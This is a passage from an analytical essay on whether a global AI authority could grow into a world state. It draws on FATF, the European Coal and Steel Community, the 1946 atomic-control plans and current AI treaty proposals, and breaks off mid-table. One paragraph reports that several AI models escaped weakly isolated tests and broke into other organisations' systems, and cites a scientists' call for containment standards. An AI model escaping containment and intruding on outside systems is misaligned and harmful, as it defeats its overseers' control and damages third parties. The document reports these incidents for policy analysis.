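These results support part of each explanation. Staff seem to start the expansion. If governments were ordering it, we would expect organisations to hire more climate staff after donors earmarked more money for climate work, but among 90 organisations with funding records, increases in earmarked money did not predict more climate hiring in the following years. Senior staff do, however, favour work that they think the leading member will reward, and they are criticised when they misjudge this. American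 officials under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump criticised the IMF's climate work, and in 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "we must make the IMF the IMF again".

There are reasons for some caution about the AI result. Liu combined AI with telecommunications because few advertisements concerned AI itself, which made up well under 1 per cent of job content across all the organisations. Liu also made a judgement call in classifying the United States, China and Indonesia as not having made global AI governance a priority, although all three had mentioned AI in their speeches. The climate estimate for organisations with indifferent leaders has a wide margin of error, so some of them may have expanded too.

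Liu's findings may be compatible with those of Hooghe and colleagues, even though the latter found no reliable effect from a dominant member. A dominant member can expand an organisation or shrink it, and over 60 years the two effects may cancel out. Formal mandates also change much more slowly than hiring. If both studies are right, a powerful member can redirect an organisation's daily work within a year or two, but neither that member nor the staff will often turn such changes into a new legal mandate.

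However, Liu's design assumes that each organisation has one leading state. A global AI authority would have at least two, and China might resist staff who followed US priorities.

### Breadth is different from power

Neither dataset contains much evidence about force. By Liu's measure, energy makes up only about 60 per cent of the IAEA's work. Much of the rest concerns health, the environment and farming, including the use of nuclear techniques to develop new seeds. This work broadens what the IAEA does, but it doesn't give inspectors any more access to the uranium at Isfahan.

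Narrow organisations sometimes have more authority over their members than broad ones. Hooghe and Marks (2014) compared 72 organisations and distinguished delegation from "pooling", in which members give up their vetoes and accept collective decisions. They found that task-specific organisations tend to pool more than general-purpose ones, which tend to delegate more. One reason is size, since most decisions would be impossible if each of 190 members had a veto. A worldwide AI authority would face the same pressure to let majorities decide.

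The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how coercive a narrow body can become. The G7 created it in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering money through banks. It has no founding treaty, no court and only a small secretariat in Paris. Its 40 members, which include the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council, agree on standards by consensus, and teams of experts assess how well each country applies them. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to comply, though most have no seat of their own at FATF.

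FATF publishes two lists of countries that fall short. Those on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses under monitoring. FATF calls on all countries to apply extra checks to those on the "blacklist" (Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in 2025) and, in the worst cases, countermeasures such as restrictions on financial dealings. FATF cannot enforce either list itself, but banks do much of the enforcing because customers in listed countries bring more paperwork and a greater risk of fines from the banks' own regulators. The IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. The Pacific island of Nauru, which faced countermeasures from December 2001, got rid of its roughly 400 shell banks (banks with no physical presence) before FATF lifted the measures in 2004.

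FATF's mandate has also grown. The organisation took on terrorist financing in October 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks, then the financing of weapons proliferation, and later cryptocurrencies. Its members renewed the mandate for fixed terms until 2019, when they made it permanent. They approved each extension themselves, and every new task still concerned illicit money.

FATF has none of the five marks of statehood, yet it has led countries that never had a vote in it to change their laws. An AI authority could acquire similar power if chip makers and cloud companies refused to serve any developer it listed. Critics are right that a body with a modest legal form can still have large effects. But FATF's power depends on its members' control of the main financial centres, and it affects weak countries much more than strong ones. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the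 invasion of Ukraine, but through 2025 it had not agreed to Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia. A world state would have to be able to coerce its strongest members too.

### Organisations that die or go dormant

Many organisations do not thrive, although people who worry about drift assume that they will. In a 2020 article, the Cambridge political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reported that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 no longer existed. These include the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation.

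In a 2018 article, Julia Gray examined 70 regional economic organisations and judged that only about half were fully alive. She called nearly two-fifths zombies because they still held meetings and paid staff but made little progress towards their goals. About a tenth were dead. Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay alive if they could act independently and recruit capable people.

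An organisation may add tasks because demand for its original work is falling, which could explain some of the growth that Liu recorded. In the 2000s few countries wanted to borrow from the IMF, and its managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, spoke of the need to keep it relevant. Senior staff took up trade and oil, and later climate and health.

The large datasets probably understate how often organisations fade. Hooghe and colleagues and Lenz and colleagues use the same dataset, which normally includes only organisations with a permanent staff of at least 30. Liu observes only organisations that are hiring. Many zombies would be missing from one dataset or the other. A new AI authority is therefore at some risk of neglect, particularly if governments create it in a moment of alarm that later passes.

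### From coal and steel to the European Union

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing all French and West German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation open to other European countries. Armies needed both materials, and Schuman said that pooling them would make war between the two countries "materially impossible". He also called the plan "a first step in the federation of Europe". The resulting European Coal and Steel Community developed into the European Union, so people who fear that a narrow authority over a strategic industry will grow into a government can cite it as a precedent.

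France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951. The Community's High Authority had nine members, who promised not to take instructions from any government. Without asking national governments, the Authority could tax coal and steel companies up to 1 per cent of the average value of their output. It could borrow money, approve or forbid mergers, and fine a firm that broke the pricing rules up to twice the value of the illegal sales. Its inspectors had the same rights as each country's own tax inspectors. National authorities had to collect the fines and could check only that the order was authentic. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has comparable power over companies.

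Supporters saw that this would reduce their countries' independence somewhat. In a British parliamentary debate on the plan, Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, said he was prepared to accept "the abrogation of national sovereignty" if the conditions were right (as Hooghe and colleagues recount), but Britain did not join.

The six countries soon went further. In 1952 they signed a treaty for a common European army, which the French parliament rejected in 1954. In 1957 they agreed on a general common market and a joint atomic energy organisation, and ten years later they merged the institutions of all three communities. In 1992 the members, by then twelve, signed a treaty that created the European Union, a common citizenship and a plan for a single currency. The expansion from two commodities to a planned common currency took about 40 years. Haas's theory fits parts of this history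 well. Monnet, the French official who drafted Schuman's declaration and became the High Authority's first president, left in 1955 to campaign for a United States of Europe. Officials and judges from the first community also formed the core of the later ones.

The Coal and Steel Community itself never became the EU. During a coal glut in 1958 and 1959, its High Authority asked for emergency powers to set production quotas, and the member governments refused. The 1957 common market treaty gave the new Commission weaker powers than the High Authority had, with no right to tax companies. The coal and steel treaty covered only coal and steel until it expired, as planned, in 2002.

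Governments built the larger organisation around the Coal and Steel Community by negotiating new treaties, which every member ratified. Andrew Moravcsik's *The Choice for Europe* (1998) attributes the main bargains to national economic interests and gives European officials little of the credit. On that reading, states decided to do more together, having declared their federal aim in advance. That might be little comfort to someone who opposed a European federation in 1951, since the first treaty made the later ones easier to reach. But a parliament could still stop the process, as France's did in 1954 when it rejected a plan for a European army.

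Seventy-five years after the 1951 treaty, the EU has some of the five marks of statehood in part and none in full.

The EU has a wide remit, but its treaty leaves national security to the member states. It still lacks the final say over its own powers. Its Court of Justice holds that EU law takes priority over national law, but several national constitutional courts accept this only within limits they claim the right to set.

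In 2019 the EU took a small step towards a force of its own when it decided to build a border corps of 10,000 officers by 2027, some of them armed. However, national governments lend most of the officers, and the host country commands them. Customs duties supply only around a tenth of the EU's budget, and most of the rest comes from national contributions. The budget is about 1 per cent of the members' combined income, while the US federal government spends more than 20 per cent of American GDP. The 1951 treaty had no withdrawal clause, but members have had an explicit right to leave since 2009, which moved the EU further from statehood.

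As the EU has grown, power within it has also spread out. Jetschke and Standaert, in *When international organisations grow, power spreads*, examined 236 treaties of 98 regional organisations from 1945 to 2016. They found that broader organisations spread power more evenly among their bodies, although they had expected it to concentrate in the most capable ones. Each EU treaty revision divided powers more evenly among the Commission, the Council, the Parliament, the Court and agencies. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of managing more complicated work. They acknowledge that they measured formal rules, and that a forceful president or a dominant member may hold more power than those rules give them.

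A global AI authority would lack several conditions that helped the EU grow. Its six founders were neighbouring democracies with related legal systems that had just lived through the same war. The United States protected them and encouraged them to unite. An AI authority would have to include military rivals, and most governments would refuse to join if its sponsors announced that it was a first step towards a world federation.

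An AI authority could share other conditions with the European Coal and Steel Community. Like steel in 1950, AI has military uses and a few large companies dominate the industry, so an authority might need to deal with those companies directly. The treaties could also be similar. Article 95 of the coal and steel treaty, a forerunner of the EU's Article 352, let the High Authority take measures the treaty had not foreseen if the member governments unanimously agreed. Negotiators who cannot predict what AI systems will be able to do in five years will be tempted to write a similar clause, perhaps without requiring unanimity. In the data of Hooghe and colleagues, open-ended commitments distinguish the organisations that grew from those that did not.

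### A technology without close precedent

None of the 44 task-specific organisations in the sample of Hooghe and colleagues has become a state, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent cases, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 44 cases this is roughly 7 per cent, which would be far too high a risk of a global tyranny. The cases are also not really independent. Hooghe and colleagues remark that, from a long historical perspective, they are studying "a single case", the liberal world order after the Second World War. They list American dominance and the absence of another world war among the things that sustained it, and an AI authority might have to operate without either.

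The record is a better guide to the effects of ordinary pressures, such as ambitious staff, lobbying and overlapping problems. These have rarely been enough to turn a narrow global organisation into a broad one, and the partial exceptions, including FATF, grew with the agreement of their leading members. An AI authority that faced only these pressures would probably grow slowly, and mostly where the United States or China wanted it to. But the average rate of one new policy field in 45 years comes from organisations whose subjects mostly changed far more slowly than AI systems, which can change greatly in a single year.

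The datasets also measure growth by counting policy fields and jobs, but an authority that held the most capable AI systems could become far more powerful without adding a policy field or advertising a new job. Neither dataset contains an organisation that controlled a technology that could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage. The IAEA comes nearest, but it only inspects.

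## Was the 1946 plan for an atomic authority a plan for world government?

In 1946 the United States proposed an international body that would have gone well beyond inspection, controlling the world's uranium and running every plant that could make bomb material in dangerous quantities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea in 2024 as a model for emerging technologies, while acknowledging how much sovereignty countries would have to give up.

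### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare an American position on atomic energy. The committee passed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. The only nuclear physicist among them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, describes how the consultants first tried to design an inspection system and then unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not work.

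The consultants' first difficulty was that a power programme and a bomb programme use much of the same material and equipment, so a treaty that banned bombs but let countries enrich uranium would rest mostly on those countries' word. To check compliance, inspectors would need to be everywhere. The consultants cited an estimate that one diffusion plant for enriching uranium would require 300 inspectors, about as many as the IAEA now has for the whole world. The inspectors would have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that capable people would want such dreary work.

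Inspectors would also fall behind the science. They could not search effectively for a kind of factory they had never heard of, so the controlling body would need its own research programme to be at least as inventive as the people trying to evade it.

The consultants thought national rivalry mattered more than any of this. As long as countries ran dangerous plants themselves, each would suspect its neighbours of preparing a bomb and so have a reason to start preparing one too. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore recommended handing the dangerous activities to an international Atomic Development Authority, after which the problem would become "both hopeful and manageable". The Authority would control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run the plants that turned them into possible bomb material. Countries could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors, under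 its supervision.

Ownership by the authority would have made inspection much simpler. If no country could lawfully run an enrichment plant, an inspector who found one would not need to work out what it was for. The plan also depended on the physical fact that only uranium could start the release of atomic energy. Barnard and colleagues remarked that control would be vastly harder if that energy could come from clay or iron.

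The consultants wanted deep control of a few activities partly to avoid shallow control of many. Their pessimism about inspection looks somewhat overdone today, since most countries that accepted the IAEA's safeguards never built a bomb. But the IAEA has an easier task than the proposed authority would have had, because the NPT lets five countries keep their weapons.

The consultants gave the authority no army. They wanted a system that would warn other countries of a violation early enough for them to respond "alone or in concert". If a government seized the authority's plants in its territory, everyone would notice, and other countries would have some of the authority's plants in their territory too.

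### Baruch adds punishment

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech, now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the proposed authority but added "condign punishments", penalties that countries would agree on in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. Baruch suggested that individuals could be held responsible, as at the Nuremberg trials. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator. He thought a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

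The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Acheson's committee had also declined to say when American production should end. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that nearly all the American advantage would disappear once the plan was fully operating. That would take years, and other countries would have to open their mines and plants in the meantime.

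Baruch never explained who would carry out the punishments. The question had come up when his team met Acheson in mid-May. According to a historian of world federalism, in an essay for the Global Governance Forum, Acheson said there were only two ways to go beyond a warning system. Countries could promise by treaty to go to war against a violator, which he thought meant little, or set up a world government that treated every war as a civil war, which he dismissed more rudely. Even without a veto to protect it legally, a great power that lost the vote would still have had its army.

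Baruch also said that before giving up a winning weapon, a country would need a guarantee against other weapons, and perhaps "against war itself". He added that a man who learns to say "A" can learn the rest of the alphabet. Anyone worried that the authority's mandate would expand could reasonably object that its sponsor was hoping for a wider mandate before the authority existed.

### World government in one field

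Oppenheimer was more explicit in a June 1946 article for the *New York Times Magazine*, parts of which Common Dreams reproduces. He described the consultants' plan as a proposal "that in the field of atomic energy there be set up a world government". Within that field, countries would renounce their sovereignty and their veto, and international law would apply. *Atomic Explosives* (Oppenheimer, 1946), which a chemistry magazine had printed on 25 May, contains the same passage with small differences.

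In the May text, he agreed that lasting peace required world government and law that bound individuals, but he doubted that anyone could fully establish either right away. Sovereignty could end through conquest or through partial renunciation, and he wanted countries to give up just enough of it for the authority to do its work. He hoped, though, that a commitment made in one field "can be extended to others". The Global Governance Forum essay points out that he never supported a world state or scrapping the UN Charter.

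By the five marks of statehood, the authority would have been far from a state. It would have governed one industry and had no troops. It might have earned some income by leasing nuclear material. A member could have withdrawn, although Oppenheimer thought a single withdrawal would end the whole arrangement.

The authority would have come closest to statehood in having the final say over its own powers. Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and safe activities was "not hard and fast". He wanted the treaty to allow for revising it, and he expected the authority, as the best-informed body, to determine where the line fell. Barnard and colleagues had likewise asked for an organisation that could readily expand or contract. By deciding which activities were dangerous, the authority would have set part of its own jurisdiction, though only within atomic energy. "World government in one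 field" therefore seems a fair description, provided the field stayed the same size.

### Gromyko's objection

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal five days after Baruch's speech. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that the proposal would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The American consultants had rejected this kind of ban as unenforceable. It would also have required the United States to destroy its bombs before any country had to admit inspectors.

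Gromyko attacked the authority itself in a March 1947 speech. Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper report of the speech, reports that he argued unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs. He said the Soviet Union could not let such a body interfere with its economic life, and that only the Security Council, where his country had a veto, should punish violators. He also expected the authority's majority to be hostile to the Soviet Union.

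"Unlimited" was an exaggeration, since the plan covered one industry, but in 1946 many people expected that industry to supply much of the world's power. The authority would have managed the larger reactors, and Baruch wanted its plants spread around the world for strategic reasons. A foreign-run body with a say over power stations would have been a serious intrusion in a country that planned its whole economy from the centre. In a note published by the U.S. Department of State, John Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, recorded Oppenheimer as saying that the proposed system was "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system".

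Gromyko's point about the majority was also sound. On 30 December 1946 the UN commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes over punishment, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. If the authority's members had voted the same way, they would have outvoted the Soviet Union on almost everything. Even delegates from other countries had grumbled privately about the veto proposal after Baruch's speech, *Time* reported.

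In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered to accept periodic international inspections of plants that countries would continue to own, which is closer to what the IAEA later adopted. The majority considered this inadequate. Oppenheimer (1948), in *International Control of Atomic Energy*, thought early success unlikely. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the majority's plan, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

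It is hard to say how much the fear of interference contributed to this result. Hatz's review lists other causes that scholars have suggested, including Cold War tensions, secrecy, domestic politics and the belief that the plan would entrench American dominance. The introduction to the University of Maryland's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. If they did not, a proposal for a weaker authority might have failed too.

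The authority never came into existence, so the case offers no evidence about whether a strong single-purpose body stays within its treaty or turns into a government. But the authority would have faced an early test. Barnard and colleagues believed that people could not reproduce the sun's fusion reactions for the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Such bombs need a fission explosion to set them off, so control of uranium might still have been enough. But someone would surely have proposed adding the fuels for fusion, lithium and heavy hydrogen, to the authority's list.

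### Could a world government deal only with security?

Others in the 1940s wanted a real world government, but one with few powers. The most famous of them, Albert Einstein, proposed in *The Atlantic* in November 1945 that it have power over all military matters and only one other power, to intervene in countries where a minority was oppressing a majority and so creating a danger of war. He named Spain and Argentina. He said he feared the tyranny of a world government but feared another war more. The power to intervene is broader than it looks, because a body that judges whether governments oppress their people has some say over every country's constitution.

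Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, worked out the most detailed version of a limited world authority in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). They proposed to rewrite the UN Charter so that all countries would disarm in stages over about ten years, keeping only the police they needed for internal order. The UN would then have the only army, with 200,000 to 600,000 full-time soldiers, recruited individually, and a larger reserve. An elected General Assembly could make binding law on disarmament and the prevention of war, and countries would keep every power the charter did not give the UN.

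The Chicago Committee to Frame a World Constitution, led by the University of Chicago's chancellor, Robert Hutchins, had already rejected such limits. In its 1948 draft, the committee traced both war and injustice to competition between sovereign states and held that a government could not cure one without the other. On this view, a world police force that ignored poverty and trade would protect whatever distribution of wealth existed when it was set up, and poorer countries would have little reason to obey it. The committee therefore gave its world republic power to tax, issue money, regulate trade and supervise migration.

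Clark and Sohn's own plan lends the Chicago view some support. They set out to write a mandate for disarmament alone but ended up with something wider. They wanted a World Equity Tribunal for political disputes that the existing world court could not settle, because states that had given up their armies would need another way to pursue their claims. Their plan also came to include a World Development Authority to reduce the gap between rich and poor countries. However, they widened the mandate openly, in a text that governments could have rejected, and lending to poor countries is a much smaller power than controlling their trade.

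### Must the disarmer be stronger than every state?

The State Department took up the question in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union both officially favoured general disarmament. It commissioned a study from Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called *A World Effectively Controlled by the United Nations* (1962). Bloomfield concluded that such control would require compulsory membership for all countries and a preponderance of power at the centre. Countries would keep only police and internal security forces, while the UN would have a substantial conventional army and perhaps 50 to 100 nuclear missiles. He openly called this world government. He also saw that if the communist threat faded enough to make an agreement possible, the West might lose its reason for wanting one.

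Behind these plans is an argument that can be set out in four steps:

1. An authority that guarantees disarmament must be able to overcome any state that resists, including the strongest.
2. To do that, it must control more force than any state has.
3. A body with more force than any state can impose its will on other subjects too.
4. Such an authority is therefore a de facto world state, whatever its mandate.

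The 1946 consultants would have rejected the first step, since their authority only had to give warning. Baruch came closer to accepting it, because he wanted certain punishment even for great powers, but he provided no means of inflicting it. Deterrence also offers a way around the first step, because an authority may not need to defeat a state if it can make cheating do that state more harm than good.

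Whether the second step is right depends on how far countries disarm. The 1946 plan would have removed only atomic weapons, so an authority able to coerce the Soviet Union by itself would have needed an army to match the Soviet one. In Clark and Sohn's disarmed world, a few hundred thousand soldiers might be enough. The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that such a force's advantage would be secure. In a 1962 article he pointed out that disarmed countries would still know how to make weapons, so a crisis could become a race to rearm. In "Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force" (1963), he asked what an international force could do if a major power began rearming. It might occupy the country, which would take a great many soldiers, or threaten to bomb it. Oppenheimer had already objected to an international stock of atomic bombs because they were "not police weapons" and would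 harm the innocent along with the guilty.

The necessary force could also belong to the members instead of the authority, as it did in Iraq in 1991. This keeps the authority weak, but it works only against states that the members are able and willing to fight, and they are unlikely to disarm the state that supplies most of their troops.

The third step depends on who commands the force, a question Schelling treated as part of the military problem. If a council of rival governments must approve every operation, a violator can hope that it will hesitate, but if the commander can act at once, governments will have little time to stop him from misusing the force. National contingents could refuse an improper order, but they could also refuse a proper one against their own country. An army that can destroy a weapons plant cannot by itself collect taxes or run courts, but its commanders could threaten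 governments into doing these things for them.

The argument is therefore strongest against the versions of the UN described by Bloomfield and by Clark and Sohn, which would have held nearly all the world's heavy weapons. Written limits on what either UN could regulate would have held only if whoever controlled those weapons chose to respect them. The argument does not work against the Acheson-Lilienthal authority, which would have left any fighting to its members and so could not guarantee that a great power would stay disarmed.

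## What powers would the proposed AI authorities have?

The authority proposed in 1946 to control atomic energy would have owned the industry's mines and most dangerous plants. Apart from plans for a joint project to build advanced AI, current proposals would give an AI authority less than that. Some would create little more than a registry and a regular meeting, while the most demanding would put foreign inspectors in every large data centre and forbid whole fields of research.

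### Standards, registries and meetings

The Finnish-Norwegian call of September 2026 mentions a new institution only in the last of its three requests. The first is for companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The second is for governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. The call is not binding. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, it sets no capability thresholds and creates no agency, so governments would have to negotiate both. The call also does not specify what states would do once the institution had convened them over a dangerous model.

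At the launch, the President of the Republic of Finland published a list of signatories made up of the European Commission and 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. Nine more countries soon joined, but by late October the United States and China had not, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. When the leaders met online that month, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme, more modest than an institution, in which interested countries would report AI failures and near misses, as the aviation industry does.

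France, which had not signed at the launch, announced its own "Paris call" on 9 November with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten companies, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven and notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments stayed out. The signatories agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone, but this falls well short of calling for a world regulator.

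On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a more specialised body. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), it would set industry-wide standards for containment, which means preventing models under development or test from reaching outside systems. It would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, and the scientists want that registry to become public eventually. They want developers to keep frontier models off external networks at first and to accept independent oversight. They wrote after several models had escaped weakly isolated tests and broken into other organisations' systems. They also argued that voluntary promises, such as those six technology companies made at the White House in September, were not enough.

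Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering errors, not an existential danger, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). Even if he is right, a registry could be useful, since much of what aviation investigators study is engineering errors. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

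In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, propose a permanent International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain a shared base of evidence, support common standards for testing and monitoring, help governments build up their own regulators, and provide a trusted forum for exchanging information about frontier risks. They say it "would not be world government for AI" and would not license every model. This leaves open the possibility of licensing some models later, but none of the tasks they list requires it. They would start with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies so that the United States and China could not hold up the work, although they consider both countries indispensable in the long run.

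None of these bodies could order a government or a company to do anything. Their influence would depend on others attaching consequences to their standards, as banks did with FATF's lists of countries that fail to control money laundering.

### Certifying countries and counting chips

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues included such consequences in their 2023 proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify states rather than companies. It would check whether a country's rules and regulators met an international minimum, and the country would continue to supervise its own developers. Members could refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI was used to make them, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The proposal borrows from FATF and from the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose auditors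 review how well governments oversee their airlines.

The proposal covers only civilian AI, so this organisation would have no authority over armed forces. It would also have little direct contact with companies. But as more industries come to use AI, the trade penalties could deprive an uncertified country of most of its exports to members. Few governments could afford to ignore the organisation, even though they could lawfully do so, just as Nauru could lawfully have ignored FATF.

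Inspection would reach further into each country. One proposal from 2025 pairs an "IAEA for AI" with a separate agreement on chips, which would serve the same role as the NPT. Inspectors could count chips much as they account for uranium, but a count would not show how the chips are being used. A company can use the same cluster to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor how chips are used as well as where they are, which is more intrusive than counting them.

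### Two plans to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. Four of its staff, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement that could last for decades. Scher and colleagues published it in a conference's proceedings in July 2026. A related text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The two texts share much of their wording, including these limits, which the writers of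 the draft treaty describe as best guesses:

| Activity | Rule in both texts |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and possible monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

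The ban would start at a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold, a level that 10,000 H100s could reach in about three days. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded that level by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could make only limited changes to them.

The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. Scher and colleagues estimate that these chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, which makes a banned training run on unmonitored hardware impractical.

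Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register of its chips. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until the authority had certified its destruction. Chip factories that the authority could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors, cameras and power meters in the data centres would help confirm that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. If the authority decided that it could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the hardware off.

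A cap on compute would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Both texts therefore restrict research into better training methods and faster AI chips. A Research Controls division would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. The draft treaty also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues restrict only work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, and exempt specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

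To verify the research bans, the authority could interview scientists and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Under the draft treaty, it could also monitor the employment and "whereabouts" of people who had worked on restricted topics. Scher and colleagues mention monitoring only employment. The American consultants of 1946 expected people to find such supervision obnoxious.

### Who would run them?

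The draft treaty and the agreement differ most in who holds power. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. Each member has one vote in the Conference of the Parties, which adopts the budget. The 15-member Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the conference. It usually decides by simple majority, and nobody has a veto. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General does the daily work.

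The United States or China could lose a vote on whether inspectors may enter a suspected site on its territory. It would then have 24 hours to let them in, although it could object to individual inspectors. The agency could carry out at most 20 such challenge inspections per country per year, unless a majority of the Council raised the limit.

Scher and colleagues would start with a Council of two members, the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a Coalition Technical Body that coordinates the work, so either country could block a challenge inspection of itself. Any laboratory in the coalition would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting where power over AI lies, and they allow for adding other influential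 states to the Council.

The power to revise the rules is the most relevant to the fear that the mandate will drift. In both texts, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of monitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Under the draft treaty, approval requires a majority of the Council members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could tighten the limits for every country in the treaty. But they could not change the treaty's purposes, because any single party can block an amendment.

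Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, any lasting change would need the consent of both the United States and China. Together, the two could amend any part of the agreement, including its purposes, without anyone else's consent. Other members could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them. The two governments would therefore have final say over the organisation's powers. Mutual suspicion would make them unlikely to enlarge those powers casually, but it would give other countries little protection if the two agreed.

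Neither authority would have troops. If a member broke the rules, the Council could call for sanctions, require the member to give up AI hardware, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Any member could also take protective action itself if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that had never joined. The texts describe this as a last resort, but in an emergency the member would not have to try sanctions first. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action.

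Scher and colleagues also list a form of coercion that does not require soldiers, a mechanism in chips that would let the Council disable them remotely if it could not verify compliance. The draft treaty mentions verification devices on chips but not a remote off switch. A switch would give the Council direct control over a country's AI computing, at least until the country's engineers found a way around it.

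Under either text, members could leave with 12 months' notice. Before leaving, a country would have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and its chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers for authoritarian ends. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This reply persuades only someone who thinks superintelligence is feasible fairly soon and weaker controls would not stop it. A reader who doubts either claim would weigh the agreement's powers against a much milder alternative. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for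 their plan does not yet exist.

### The proposals and the five marks

The proposals with the most government support are also the least specific, so several cells in this table reflect missing detail rather than a limit on the authority's powers.

| Proposed body | Subject matter | Final say over its powers | Own force | Own revenue | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution in the Finnish-Norwegian call | Frontier AI | Not specified | None proposed | Not specified | Not specified |
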